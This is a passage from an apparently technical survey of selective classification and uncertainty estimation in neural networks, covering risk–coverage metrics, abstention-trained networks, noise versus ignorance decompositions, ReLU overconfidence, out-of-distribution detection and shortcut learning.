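Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on real data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one method had higher accuracy and better ordering than another but a worse AURC. The four most confident of its 446 errors accounted for much of its worse AURC, and those four images were ambiguous or had the wrong label. When they ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

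The AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods, but it isn't right for every user. Someone who plans to answer only the 5% of inputs with the highest confidence scores has good reason to care about errors at those scores, and AUGRC gives those errors less weight. Both measures also average over coverages that a given user would never choose, so Traub and colleagues suggest limiting the range when some coverages are irrelevant.

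Neither measure accounts for how harmful an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even when one makes much more harmful errors, and that this holds for any measure that depends only on where the errors fall in the ranking. A system that is most confident about its missed cancers would get the same result as one most confident about its false alarms.

### What the gap to the bound consists of

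Rabanser and Papernot study the gap between the perfect-ordering bound and the accuracy a system achieves at the same coverage. They try to divide this gap into parts so that engineers can see whether to improve the data, the network or the score. For two classes, they bound the gap by at most the sum of three terms at the chosen coverage: label noise in the answered inputs, an approximation term for a network that falls short of the best possible rule, and a ranking term for answering the wrong inputs.

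The bound is wrong as printed because of its approximation term. This term is the average difference, among answered inputs, between the chance that the network is right and the chance that the label is 1. For a classifier that always answers 1, these chances are equal, so the term is zero however bad the classifier is. Suppose the label is 1 with a chance of 40% on every input. The classifier is then right 40% of the time, while the perfect-ordering bound at 40% coverage is 100%, so the gap is 0.6. The noise term is 0.4, because even the best rule, always answering 0, would be wrong that often. The ranking term is zero because all the inputs are alike. The three terms add up to 0.4, which is less than the gap.

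An exact identity can replace the bound. For an input $x$, let $p_f(x)$ be the chance that the network's answer is right and $p^*(x)$ the chance that the likeliest class is right. The chance of an error is $1 - p_f(x)$, which equals $(1 - p^*(x)) + (p^*(x) - p_f(x))$. Averaging over the inputs the system answers gives

$$R = \underbrace{E[\,1 - p^*(X) \mid \text{answered}\,]}_{\text{unavoidable noise}} + \underbrace{E[\,p^*(X) - p_f(X) \mid \text{answered}\,]}_{\text{excess over the best rule}}.$$

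In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, as it should be. At coverages up to $a$, the gap is $R$. Above that, it is $R$ minus $1 - a/\phi$, the error rate that even a perfect ordering would have. The ordering has no separate term because it determines which inputs the averages cover. A good score lowers the noise among the answers by withholding ambiguous inputs, and lowers the excess by withholding inputs the network handles badly.

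The experiments don't depend on the faulty bound, because Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap directly. To vary the noise, they tested networks on pictures whose labels people had disagreed about, and the gap was wider where people disagreed more. They also compared a small convolutional network (one that scans an image with local filters) with two larger ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows the ECE and the gap averaged over all coverages. The figures come from Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which contains the same experiments.

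| Confidence score | Small network: gap / ECE | ResNet-18: gap / ECE | WideResNet-50: gap / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

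Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but left its gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels, and deep ensembles reduced the gap because they change how inputs rank by confidence.

The largest reduction came from using a bigger network, but not all of it was due to better ordering. The average gap is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering, also called the excess AURC. Researchers introduced it to isolate the quality of the ordering, but Traub and colleagues note that it also depends on accuracy. A random ordering has an average gap of $-a \ln a$, where $a$ is the network's accuracy. This is 0.35 at 50% accuracy and only 0.09 at 90%, so a more accurate network can have a smaller gap even if its scores are worthless.

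This affects how to interpret Rabanser and Papernot's test of Gemma 3, a Google language model, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion weights raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and cut the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082. But a random ordering would have had gaps of 0.308 and 0.219 at those accuracies, so the model's gap rose from 35% to 37% of the random one. On a second benchmark, the ratio stayed at 35%. The larger model made fewer errors, but by this comparison it was no better at ranking them below its correct answers.

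Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the networks' internal features contained information about errors that was missing from the confidence score. They trained a small second network to predict from these features whether each of the image classifier's answers would be wrong. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew substantially during training when confidence was the plain softmax score, with or without temperature scaling. The advantage stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and deep ensembles. On a harder task, distinguishing 196 car models, it was that small only for the ensemble.

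### Networks trained to abstain

Plain softmax scores leave out useful information, so it seems sensible to train a network to abstain instead of adding a threshold afterwards. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the main designs.

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, has a shared body with three outputs, or heads. One head classifies the input. A selection head produces a number $k(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is high if the system should answer. An auxiliary head classifies every input and serves only in training, to stop the shared body from specialising too much in the inputs the system answers. Training minimises

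$$\alpha\left[\frac{E[\ell(x)\,k(x)]}{E[k(x)]} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\ \phi_0 - E[k(x)]\bigr)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,E[\ell_{\text{aux}}(x)].$$

The fraction is a smooth version of selective risk, where $\ell$ is the classification head's cross-entropy loss. The squared term penalizes coverage below a target $\phi_0$. Without it, the network could reduce its loss by selecting almost nothing. The last term is the auxiliary head's loss, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. Because the target is part of the loss, an engineer who wants a different coverage should ideally retrain the network.

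Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, adds an abstention output to the softmax and treats the outputs as bets. The network can spread its stake over the classes or hold some of it in reserve. If $s_y$ is the stake on the true class and $r$ the reserve, the loss is

$$-\log\left(s_y + \frac{r}{o}\right),$$

where the engineer chooses $o$, a number greater than one. Holding everything in reserve gives a loss of $\log o$ whatever the true class is. Working out the best bet shows that the network should do this exactly when no class has a probability above $1/o$. The reserve therefore builds something like Chow's rule into training, and a higher $o$ makes the network readier to answer. In use, the system abstains when the reserve is above a threshold.

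These designs can reduce the gap. In his thesis, Rabanser compared the plain softmax score with SelectiveNet, which he trained separately for each of five target coverages, on four sets of small images. SelectiveNet's average gap was 0.008 against 0.019 on pictures of clothing, 0.015 against 0.019 on CIFAR-10, and 0.004 against 0.008 on house numbers. On traffic signs, both had a gap of 0.001.

The advantage looks less dependable in broader tests. Pugnana and colleagues noted that earlier comparisons had covered at most ten datasets and seven methods, so they tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. They judged each method on its selective error rate, whether it kept to its target coverage, which classes it rejected most and how it behaved with unfamiliar inputs. No method was best overall, and most differences were not statistically significant. The methods may still differ in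 quality, but results on four datasets are a poor guide to how a method will perform on another.

Training a network to abstain may also help for a reason that has little to do with the abstention output. Pugnana and colleagues included variants that Feng and colleagues proposed as an improvement in 2023. These variants train a network with SelectiveNet or self-adaptive training, then ignore its learned abstention score and use the largest softmax output instead. If they are an improvement, the training helps by producing a better classifier, rather than through the extra output.

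### Other scores for a finished network

Engineers often can't retrain a network, so researchers have proposed many scores that work with an already trained one. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared the largest softmax output with 18 alternatives on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 77 sets of blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual pictures. On a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to the others, the softmax output had an average AUROC of 0.854, and none of the 18 did better. On two convolutional networks, only one alternative did as well. Several scores designed to detect unfamiliar objects did much worse, and on the vision transformer some scored below 0.5, the AUROC of a random ordering.

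Shin and Kim's explanation is that many alternatives measure how clearly an image belongs to its class, which the softmax output already reflects. Their score, CANARY, is meant to capture what the softmax output misses. It measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of correctly classified training images of the same predicted class, ignoring the directions in which features vary most, and combines this distance with the softmax output. The AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, where the softmax output was weakest. These gains are small and come from altered images, so they don't show how much CANARY would help on ordinary ones.

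Another popular idea is to trust an answer if it stays the same when the input changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* by slightly altering each image in six ways, including rotation, blurring and compression. On unaltered test data, this consistency score was worse at detecting errors than the softmax output in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

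They also explain why. A small alteration can change the answer only if it moves the class scores enough to erase the top class's lead, which the original output already shows. Consistency can therefore add information only if the scores move further on wrong answers than on right ones with the same lead. In their measurements, the scores moved barely further on wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.515. Consistency was more useful when noise or an attacker had distorted the softmax output itself.

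### Calibration and ordering in large image models

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the deep image networks of the time were overconfident, while a much smaller network from the 1990s was well calibrated. Many people came to believe that larger networks are worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models, particularly those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Size and the amount of training data did not fully explain the difference, which suggests that network design matters. Rabanser's results on CIFAR-100 show no consistent trend with size either, since the smallest network had the highest ECE and the middle one the lowest.

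The network's design also seems to affect ordering. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that some of the vision transformers gave better uncertainty estimates than every other network. An earlier version with 484 classifiers, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), claimed more broadly that vision transformers as a whole were best "judging by any aspect", including calibration. The classifiers were ready-made and differed in training as well as design, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two.

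Networks differ widely in the accuracy they can reach by abstaining. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a competing convolutional network, did not reach even 95% at any coverage, so more than one answer in twenty would be wrong even if the system answered only the inputs on which that network was most confident. In *On selective classification under distribution shift*, Cattelan and Silva write that many ImageNet classifiers appear to have a "broken" confidence estimator. Kalita and Singh cite evidence that engineers can often repair such faults without retraining, so when an accurate network has a poor risk–coverage curve, it may be worth trying another confidence score before giving up on the network.

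## Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

A network can give a confidence of 50% for different reasons. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that half of all patients with such a scan need one. Or the scan may be clear to a specialist, but the network hasn't learned to recognize the detail that shows whether a cast is needed. The scan may also come from a different source than the training data, such as a vet's scan of a dog's leg, in which case the network could as easily have given 99%.

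The right response depends on whether the uncertainty comes from noise, ignorance or an unfamiliar input. A hospital can't determine this from a single score, so researchers have tried to split the score into parts.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual split starts from entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For probabilities $p_y$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y,$$

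measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss with a certain result has 0.

One set of probabilities can't express ignorance about the probabilities themselves. That takes several candidate sets $p_\theta$, each with a weight for how plausible it is. For a coin, $\theta$ is the bias, meaning the chance of heads. If $\bar p$ is the weighted average of the candidates and $Y$ is the result, then

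$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E_\theta[H(p_\theta)]}_{\text{expected entropy (noise)}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information (ignorance)}}.$$

The expected entropy is the uncertainty about the toss that would remain, on average, if someone revealed the bias. The mutual information is the uncertainty that revealing the bias would remove, on average. It is zero when all the candidates agree and grows as they disagree more.

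The table shows this calculation for three beliefs about a coin. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for the second and third beliefs, and those for the fair coin follow from the formula. The last column gives the share of tosses a person could call correctly after learning the coin's bias.

| Belief about the coin | Total | Noise | Ignorance | Right calls once the bias is known |
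|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Every bias from 0 to 100% equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 75% |
| "Always heads" and "always tails" equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The 0.72 is the average entropy over all biases, which works out at $1/(2\ln 2)$.

The average chance of heads is 50% in every row, so anyone forced to call the next toss will be right half the time. Chow's rule depends only on that chance, so it would treat the three coins alike. The split between noise and ignorance matters when deciding what to do after abstaining. More tosses won't help predict a fair coin, but a single toss settles whether a coin always lands heads or always tails. If every bias is equally likely, one toss helps a little. After a head, the chance of another is two in three, and the entropy of the next toss falls from 1 bit to 0.92.

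### Whether ignorance means disagreement

Wimmer and colleagues think the ignorance column is wrong. Someone who considers every bias equally likely knows nothing about the coin, yet the formula gives them only 0.28 bits of ignorance, while it gives the maximum to someone who has ruled out every bias except always heads and always tails. They argue that mutual information measures conflict between the candidates rather than a lack of knowledge.

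Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same coin to show how far researchers are from a common definition of ignorance. Those who equate ignorance with disagreement say it is at its maximum in the bottom row. Those who measure it by the number of remaining candidates say it is close to zero there, since only two are left. A third group measures it by distance from the training data and would first ask how many similar coins the learner had seen.

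Which definition is better depends on what someone wants to know. A person studying the coin wants its bias, and has made great progress by cutting the possibilities down to two. But a person who has to predict the toss cares about the bias only as far as it changes the prediction. Learning it would raise their success rate from 50% to 75% in the middle row and to 100% in the bottom row. Mutual information ranks the rows in the same order. The aim in abstention is to find out whether better knowledge would lead to better answers, so disagreement is the more useful definition there.

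Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the formula's estimate of noise depends on the learner's ignorance, so the two quantities it adds together aren't independent. Before any tosses, a learner can't know how noisy the coin is. The true noise could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, but the formula still gives a guess of 0.72. Wimmer and colleagues also prove that if total uncertainty and ignorance both start at the same maximum, as they think both should, subtracting ignorance from the total gives zero noise, even when the coin is fair.

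Experiments show the same entanglement. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The noise in the data stayed the same, but in three of four cases the noise estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. In another test, they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels, which ruined accuracy. In most cases the ignorance estimate stayed low and hardly moved. Kirchhof and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mucsányi and others in which the two estimates ranked inputs very similarly, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The noise estimate was about as good as the ignorance estimate at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Some of this overlap may be genuine, since ambiguous inputs lie near the boundary between classes, where separately trained networks are also most likely to disagree.

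A coin toss normally counts as noise, but it can count as ignorance under another model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance.

The choice of model matters in practice when the model is too simple, as when engineers fit straight lines to a curved boundary. With plenty of data, all the lines end up in nearly the same wrong place. Because they agree, the formula counts their errors as noise, although a more flexible model would remove them. The inconsistency disappears when the models are flexible enough, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, but engineers can't easily check whether theirs are. In a test in *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), an ensemble trained on a large dataset missed a rapidly changing part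 of the pattern and still gave low uncertainty there. Networks that have all learned the same shortcut can agree on a wrong answer in the same way.

### Three ways to produce the signal

A single trained network gives only one set of probabilities, so the formula needs candidates from somewhere else.

A **deep ensemble** separates noise from ignorance by training several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network gives softmax outputs for a new input. The entropy of the average output is the total uncertainty, the average of the separate entropies is the noise, and the difference between the two is the ignorance.

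Suppose five networks examine two scans, and their average predicted chance of disease is 60% for both. The total uncertainty is 0.97 bits for each scan. On the first scan, all five networks give 60%, so all 0.97 bits count as noise. On the second, three give 98% and two give 3%. Each network is nearly certain, so the average entropy is only 0.16 bits, and the other 0.81 bits are disagreement between the networks.

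The method works because a large network can fit its training data in many ways, and different starting weights lead to different solutions. The networks tend to agree on inputs where the training data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. An ensemble usually has five networks, so it needs five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage.

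**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one training run. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which discourages the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The system runs the same input through the network many times with different units switched off and treats the outputs like those of an ensemble. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) explain in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* that multiplying the trained weights by a random pattern of zeros and ones draws a sample from an approximate distribution over possible networks.

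The samples are all variations on one trained network, though, so they differ less than separately trained networks do. Gillis and Trappenberg write that the method tends to underestimate ignorance, particularly far from the training data. The dropout rate also controls both how strongly training restrains the network and how large the estimated uncertainty is. Müller and colleagues tested a variant that skips whole blocks of layers instead of single units, and found slightly better calibration and ranking on object detection than with ordinary dropout.

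**Distance-aware networks** measure how far a new input's internal features lie from those of the training data, instead of using disagreement. A normal network may give a very strange input the same features as a familiar one, so engineers constrain the layers during training so that distant inputs stay roughly far apart in the features. For the measurement, SNGP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. DUQ measures the distance to the centre of each class. DDU estimates how densely the training features fill the area around the new input's features, and uses that density to measure ignorance and the softmax entropy to measure noise. All three need only one pass through one network.

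Gillis and Trappenberg rate the methods on published results. "High" means comparable to deep ensembles, and "medium" means clearly better than the largest softmax output but worse than deep ensembles.

| Method | Cost of training | Cost per answer | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ × | $M$ × | High | High |
| Monte Carlo dropout, $S$ passes | 1 × | $S$ × | Medium | Medium |
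| SNGP | Slightly over 1 × | 1 × | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| DUQ, DDU and similar | Slightly over 1 × | 1 × | High | Medium to high |

On these ratings, the distance-aware networks seem to offer the best trade-off. But their ratings rest mainly on papers by their designers, and the underlying studies used different networks and datasets. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite a warning that the quality of such estimates depends heavily on design and training choices.

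Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, which tracked accuracy and calibration as the test data moved further from the training data. Every method got worse, but ensembles held up best, and Monte Carlo dropout generally did less well. The comparison also found that networks with good calibration on ordinary data could be confidently wrong on shifted data. That finding still holds, and the guarantees of conformal prediction weaken under shift too. The ranking of methods is now dated, because the comparison came before the distance-aware networks above and vision transformers.

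Later work has also made the ensembles' lead look smaller. Gillis and Trappenberg report that it narrows once engineers calibrate the individual networks, and that much of it comes from using several times as much computation. Kirsch found in 2025 that when models are very large, networks meant to be independent can behave like a much smaller ensemble. They then disagree little, even when their answers are wrong. With language models, developers often sample several answers to one question instead of training several models.

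### What a second label adds

None of these methods guarantees that its noise estimate matches the real noise. The obstacle is in the data, as Ahdritz and colleagues show with the cast example.

A network may give a 50% chance of needing a cast to every scan in a large group that it can't tell apart. All the scans might be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast while the other half clearly don't. If each scan has only one label, the labels look like a random mixture of half "cast" and half "no cast" in both cases. The labels therefore can't show which case is true, and collecting more scans with one label each doesn't help.

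A second independent label for each scan shows whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. Two doctors' labels match only half the time if every scan is ambiguous, but always match if every scan is clear.

The chance of two heads in two tosses is 1/4 for a fair coin, 1/3 if every bias is equally likely, and 1/2 if the coin always lands the same way, with heads and tails equally likely. If the tosses were independent, the chance would be 1/4 in all three cases. Subtracting that 1/4 leaves 0, 1/12 and 1/4, which are the variances of the bias under the three beliefs.

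Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. They train a network to predict two labels for the same input, and then measure how much its prediction of one label changes when it receives the other. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour, since only a student who doesn't know the answer gains by copying. If $p$ is the predicted chance of "cast" and $p'$ is the chance after another doctor has said "cast", the estimated variance is

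$$V = p\,(p' - p).$$

For the ambiguous scans, the other doctor's label adds no information, so $p' = p = 0.5$ and $V = 0$. For the clear scans that the network can't tell apart, $p' = 1$ and $V = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance is correct on average across the inputs that the network treats alike. On small photographs labeled by many people, their estimates were more accurate than those of several existing methods.

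Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels and prove a similar guarantee for the entropy split. The noise estimate equals the true noise averaged over all inputs that get the same prediction. Two labels per input are enough for this if noise is measured as the chance that two independent labels differ. Other measures may require more labels, and the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ with $k$ labels per input.

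A second label is expensive in medicine because it means paying a second doctor. Some labels, such as whether a patient recovered, can't be repeated because each patient has only one outcome. Two doctors may also make the same mistake for the same reason, in which case their labels match and the method counts the scan as unambiguous. The guarantee is an average over inputs like those that were labeled twice, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar input such as a scan of a dog's leg.

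### Confidence far from the training data

An ordinary network's confidence provably fails on inputs far enough from the training data. Many deep networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, such a network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

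The proof has three steps.

1. Each unit is either on (passing its number along) or off (giving zero). While the same units stay on, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so every class score changes in a straight line as the input changes. There are finitely many on–off patterns, and each one covers a region of inputs with flat sides and no dents.
2. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a region without dents can't enter it again. As there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good.
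3. In that last region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows without limit. The softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence of 100%.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which makes ties extremely rare. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption everywhere it matters.

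Suppose in the last region the score for "cat" is $0.2\alpha + 1$ and the score for "dog" is $0.1\alpha + 1.5$. The lead of "cat" over "dog", $0.1\alpha - 0.5$, determines the confidence.

| Factor $\alpha$ | Lead of "cat" | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | dog | 59.9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | cat | 62.2% |
| 50 | 4.5 | cat | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5 | cat | 99.99% |

Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger $\alpha$. A temperature of 10 divides the lead by 10, but at $\alpha = 1{,}000$ the confidence is above 99.99% again. An abstention rule with a threshold on the softmax output would therefore accept these inputs.

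An ensemble may do better, because the theorem applies to each network separately. Far enough from the training data, every member assigns almost all its probability to one class, so the expected entropy approaches zero and any remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement between members. That uncertainty also disappears if the members all predict the same class.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be infinitely far from the training data. They scaled up the pixel values in images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 29 for three others. When they moved the results back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%, so the weakness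 also affects valid images.

To reduce this overconfidence, they also trained on noise images, pushing the outputs towards equal probabilities for all classes. They included noise images altered to raise the network's confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of overconfident answers on the noise images above fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, with no loss of accuracy. For a network trained on house numbers, it fell only to 50.2%.

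Training on noise made the CIFAR-10 network much better at telling its own kind of photograph from pictures of house numbers, but no better at telling it from the similar photographs of other objects in CIFAR-100. The AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. It rose from 0.850 to 0.981 for house numbers and went from 0.856 to 0.852 for CIFAR-100.

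Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. In these networks, each class score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the scores are close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability. DUQ uses the same kind of distance, but its features come from a deep network, so its reliability depends on how well they preserve distances between inputs.

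### Detectors that use the classifier

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Most methods compute a score from a trained classifier's class scores or internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no such score can be reliable, because the classifier's training never required it to learn how inputs from other sources differ from its training data.

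A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may classify an airplane as a cat with high confidence. Training reinforces whatever features separate the two animals. If pointed shapes are a sign of a cat, the airplane's wings and tail may count as strong evidence for "cat". An airplane looks nothing like a cat to a person, but the network may have discarded the differences a person sees because they didn't help it tell cats from dogs.

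The class scores show only how clearly the network favors one class over the others, and the features show only whether the input is unusual in ways that matter for telling those classes apart. Either can look normal for an unfamiliar input. A familiar input can also be mistaken for an unfamiliar one because it is hard to classify, such as a photograph containing both a cat and a dog.

Li and colleagues tested a case where this should happen. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance, a common detector of unfamiliar inputs, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre, allowing for how much the training features vary in each direction. It detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better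 than the 0.5 of random guessing.

This example is extreme, because a network can separate three classes without learning much about animals. Networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes did better but still failed often. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors based on class scores accepted more than 60% of the foreign images on average across 14 of these networks. Familiar images that could have several correct labels were especially hard to tell from foreign ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

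To find out how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on features from both familiar and foreign images. Real detectors can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance what the foreign inputs will be. Even with this training, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest foreign images when it used features from the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong because the classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have found more information. Real detectors did worse than the linear classifier, and much of their shortfall came from using features that were irrelevant to the foreign images. The relevant features differed for each foreign dataset.

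Li and colleagues then go through the usual remedies:

- **Combining scores and features** helped with some networks and datasets but gave no consistent advantage. When a foreign input matches familiar ones in both respects, the combination can't detect it either.
- **Training on foreign examples**, with equal probabilities for every class as the target, improved detection on most of the test sets. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, because the network had learned to be unsure about anything unusual.
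- **Adding a class for "anything else"** worked only when the foreign examples in training resembled those met later. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines could recognise bottles and cans as foreign, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- **Larger networks and more data** reduced the errors slowly and left a large gap.

They also reject the idea that ignorance, meaning disagreement between candidates, reveals foreign inputs. As training data accumulate, the candidates converge and stop disagreeing, even though foreign inputs are still foreign. In their experiment with a single trainable layer, more data made detection worse. The argument is strongest for simple models like that one, where enough data determine every weight. Large networks can agree on everything that resembles the training data and still differ elsewhere, so more data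 need not remove all the useful disagreement, though the networks may still agree on a given foreign input.

The most natural alternative is a generative model, which learns how common different inputs are and could flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why rarity isn't enough. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and foreign ones are scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives 1.5 and −1.5 the same density. But the foreign source produces numbers near 1.5 about 2.7 times as often as the familiar source does, and numbers near −1.5 less than 1% as often. Deciding which of the two is foreign therefore requires some idea of what foreign inputs look like. In Li and colleagues' tests on real images, models that described the familiar data better were sometimes worse at detecting foreign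 data.

### Flagging errors instead

A defender of abstention can accept most of this and reply that a selective classifier only needs to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, regardless of where the input came from, and that many inputs from unfamiliar sources are classified correctly. If a hospital buys a new scanner, all of its images come from a new source, but withholding every answer would discard useful ones if the network still reads the images correctly.

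Some of the failures that Li and colleagues describe may not be failures for a selective classifier. Low confidence on a familiar photograph with several possible labels is a false alarm for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it may be a good reason for a selective classifier to abstain. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Scores based on its uncertainty missed more than 95% of the inputs from a second dataset, SNLI, but SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have been right to be confident. They write that in many uses it is better for a network to cope with mild shifts than to flag them. Detecting unfamiliar inputs can also conflict with detecting errors. In Shin and Kim's comparison, several scores designed for unfamiliar objects were worse at ranking errors than the plain softmax output.

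The reply fails when the input belongs to a class that isn't on the network's list. Every answer is then an error, so a score that can't detect the new class can't flag the error either. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs belongs to new classes, and the system answers a share $c$ of the familiar inputs and a share $c'$ of the new ones. If $r$ is its error rate on the familiar inputs it answers, the selective risk is

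$$R = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,c\,r + \varepsilon\,c'}{(1-\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon\,c'}.$$

Suppose the network for airplanes, cats and trucks receives 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show dogs, and gets 45 of the 900 familiar pictures wrong. Suppose also that its score ranks those 45 below every familiar picture it gets right. Withholding answers on the 180 lowest-ranked familiar pictures then removes all 45 errors and leaves 720 correct answers. If the score treats dogs like familiar pictures, the system also answers 80 of the 100 dogs. Its selective risk is then 80/800, or 10%, although it answers no familiar picture wrongly. Raising the threshold doesn't help as long as it removes dogs and familiar pictures at the same rate. If the score let only 20 dogs through and the system still answered the same 720 familiar pictures, the risk would be 20/740, or 2.7%.

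How much the critique matters therefore depends on how often new classes appear and whether anyone can predict them. A hospital can list many of the images that might reach a chest X-ray network by mistake, such as those of hands and knees, and train a separate filter to reject them. Developers of driverless cars have no such list because, as Li and colleagues note, the unfamiliar things on the road are different each time.

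## Shortcuts: confident answers for the wrong reason

A selective classifier can also fail on an object from a class it was trained to recognise. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them may mislabel a cow on a beach with high confidence, and the abstention rule will then accept the answer.

### How networks learn shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such failures together as "shortcut learning" in a 2020 paper. In one of their examples, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear in other places, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

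At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. All three also work on test pictures from the same source, so neither the training data nor the test can show which one the network has learned. People would choose shape, but the data doesn't favor it over the other two.

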